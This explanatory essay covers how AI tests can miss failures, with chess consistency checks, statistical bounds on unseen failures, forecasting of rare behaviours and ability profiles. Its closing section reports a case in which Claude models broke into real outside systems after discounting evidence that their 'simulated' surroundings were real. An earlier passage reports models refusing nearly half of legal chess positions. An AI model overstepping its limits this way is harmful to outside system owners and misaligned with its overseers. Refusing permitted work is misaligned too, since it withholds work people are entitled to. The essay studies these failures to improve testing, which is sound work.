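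All six models failed when the researchers rotated a board without pawns by 180 degrees. Even the best was consistent on only 10.6 percent of the 500 pairs. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, nearly always labeling them illegal. In 818 cases, the output gave one side more than one king, although each side always had exactly one. So the models often misread the positions before evaluating them. They did much better when the researchers reflected the board from left to right, with GPT-5.1 consistent on 73 percent of pairs. A reflection keeps each row in its place, so the text looks more familiar.

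The boards without pawns were already odd before rotation, because the researchers had made random moves and then removed all the pawns. But the models declined to evaluate only 355 of these positions before rotation, so the oddness can't explain most of the failures. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first, and all six are older than the models that did so well on ARC-AGI-3. We therefore can't infer much from the results about what the best models can do in late 2026 when they have time to think. The results are better evidence of how a test can mislead. GPT-5.1 looked by far the worst when judged by the average gap between its evaluations of rotated pairs. But it had given ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, whereas DeepSeek's much lower average came from only 32 pairs, because DeepSeek had declined to answer or claimed a forced checkmate in the rest.

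A consistency check needs a list of rules but not a list of situations that might cause trouble, since a computer can apply one rule to millions of positions. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks, so passing them doesn't show that an answer is right. Fixing one inconsistency also may not reduce others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question it forecast, serious contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

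### Estimating what the test has missed

Statistics can put a limit on the failures that a test hasn't found. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1 percent.

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is always close to three divided by the number of trials. The tester doesn't need to know what might go wrong. But a system that people use a million times a day could fail 1,000 times a day and stay within this limit. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

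When a test does find failures, their variety gives a clue to how many kinds remain. Say that testers sort the failures in 10,000 cases into types, and 40 of these types occur exactly once. The chance that the next case brings a type they haven't seen is then about

40/10,000 = 0.4 percent.

To see why, imagine removing one of the 10,000 cases at random. Exactly 40 of them show a type of failure that is missing from the other 9,999. The next case is in much the same position as the one removed, so its chance of showing a new type is about 40 in 10,000. Alan Turing devised this estimate with I. J. Good while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If every type had turned up many times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the testers could be fairly sure that they had seen most of what this source of cases would produce. The estimate doesn't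 identify the new types or measure how much harm they do. It also depends on how finely the testers sort failures, since splitting types into smaller ones leaves more of them with a single case.

Both calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose an automated car fails on half of all trips in thick fog and never otherwise, and its test region has such fog on one trip in 10,000. The failure rate there is 0.005 percent, and the chance of 3,000 trips without a failure is 86 percent. The tester reports a limit of 0.1 percent, which is correct for that region. If the company then moves the car to a coast with fog on one trip in ten, it fails on 5 percent of trips, or 50 times the limit. The count of new types fails for the same reason, since a problem that occurs only in fog may not appear among the 10,000 cases. Neither estimate holds against an adversary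 who chooses the cases.

Counting failures also ignores near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test question is to produce a particular unwanted answer, even if the model never gives that answer during the test. Most questions have a tiny probability of producing it, but a few are much riskier. The more questions one asks, the riskier the worst of them tends to be, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They used the pattern to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

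This improves on the rule of three for a company that tests a model on thousands of questions and then deploys it to answer billions. But the tester must name the unwanted behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can forecast only how often a known kind of failure will occur at a larger scale. The test questions must also resemble the ones that users will ask, and the forecast can be wrong if those change.

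### Describing what a system can handle

If conditions are going to change, testers can try to find out which features of a task a system can cope with and then compare them with the new task. A single score is of little use for this. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions that need specialist knowledge and questions that need long reasoning:

| | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Score on the test | Score if 80% need reasoning |
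|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Model B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 76% |

The two models have the same score, but B is much the better choice for a job that mostly needs reasoning.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as different kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model rate each question on all of them. For each scale, they then estimated the level of demand at which a given model was as likely to fail as to succeed. These levels make up the model's ability profile. They tested 15 language models on 63 tasks and used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. On tasks and benchmarks left out of the predictor's training, the predictions were better than those of programs that worked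 directly from the question text.

A profile like this can show that a job needs more than a system can do, even if nobody has tested the system on that job. But it covers only the demands that have scales. Before 2022, nobody profiling Go programs would have included a scale for counting the liberties of a ring of stones, so KataGo would have had an excellent profile. Someone also has to rate the new task, and they can't rate a demand that nobody foresees until the system is in use.

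Any test will miss some surprises, so it matters whether a system stops or asks for help when a case is unfamiliar. Asking is worthwhile when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the burden of asking. If a mistake would be 100 times as bad as interrupting a supervisor, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent. Even a threshold this low fails if the system stays confident when it is likely to be wrong, as KataGo did. Examining a network's internals can sometimes reveal uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't show, but mainly on tasks whose workings researchers already know.

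Testers can measure this by including cases that the system should refuse, but they also have to count the cases it refuses without good reason. Hu and colleagues also gave their six models 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings, which the models were supposed to reject. Rejection rates ran from 44 percent for DeepSeek to 96 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But together the models refused nearly half of the rotated positions, which were legal, and supervisors would soon learn to ignore a system that refused so often.

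In the summer of 2026, some tests failed because the models and their testers shared a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything around them was simulated, and believed it themselves, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

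The testers had prepared many kinds of problems for the models, but the condition that mattered lay outside the test they had imagined. In some ways the models were better placed than the testers to discover the mistake, because only the models saw the evidence. They also had reason to dismiss that evidence, since they had been told what to believe and a good simulation is supposed to look real. Asking a person would have done far less harm than breaking into someone else's system.

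Now that this has happened, developers can test for it. They could tell a model on a network that really is closed that everything is simulated, add signs that one of the systems belongs to an outsider, and record whether the model stops to ask. They would also need trials without such signs to find out how often it stops unnecessarily. Someone would still have to check the network connection from outside before each test, because a model may miss the signs or explain them away.
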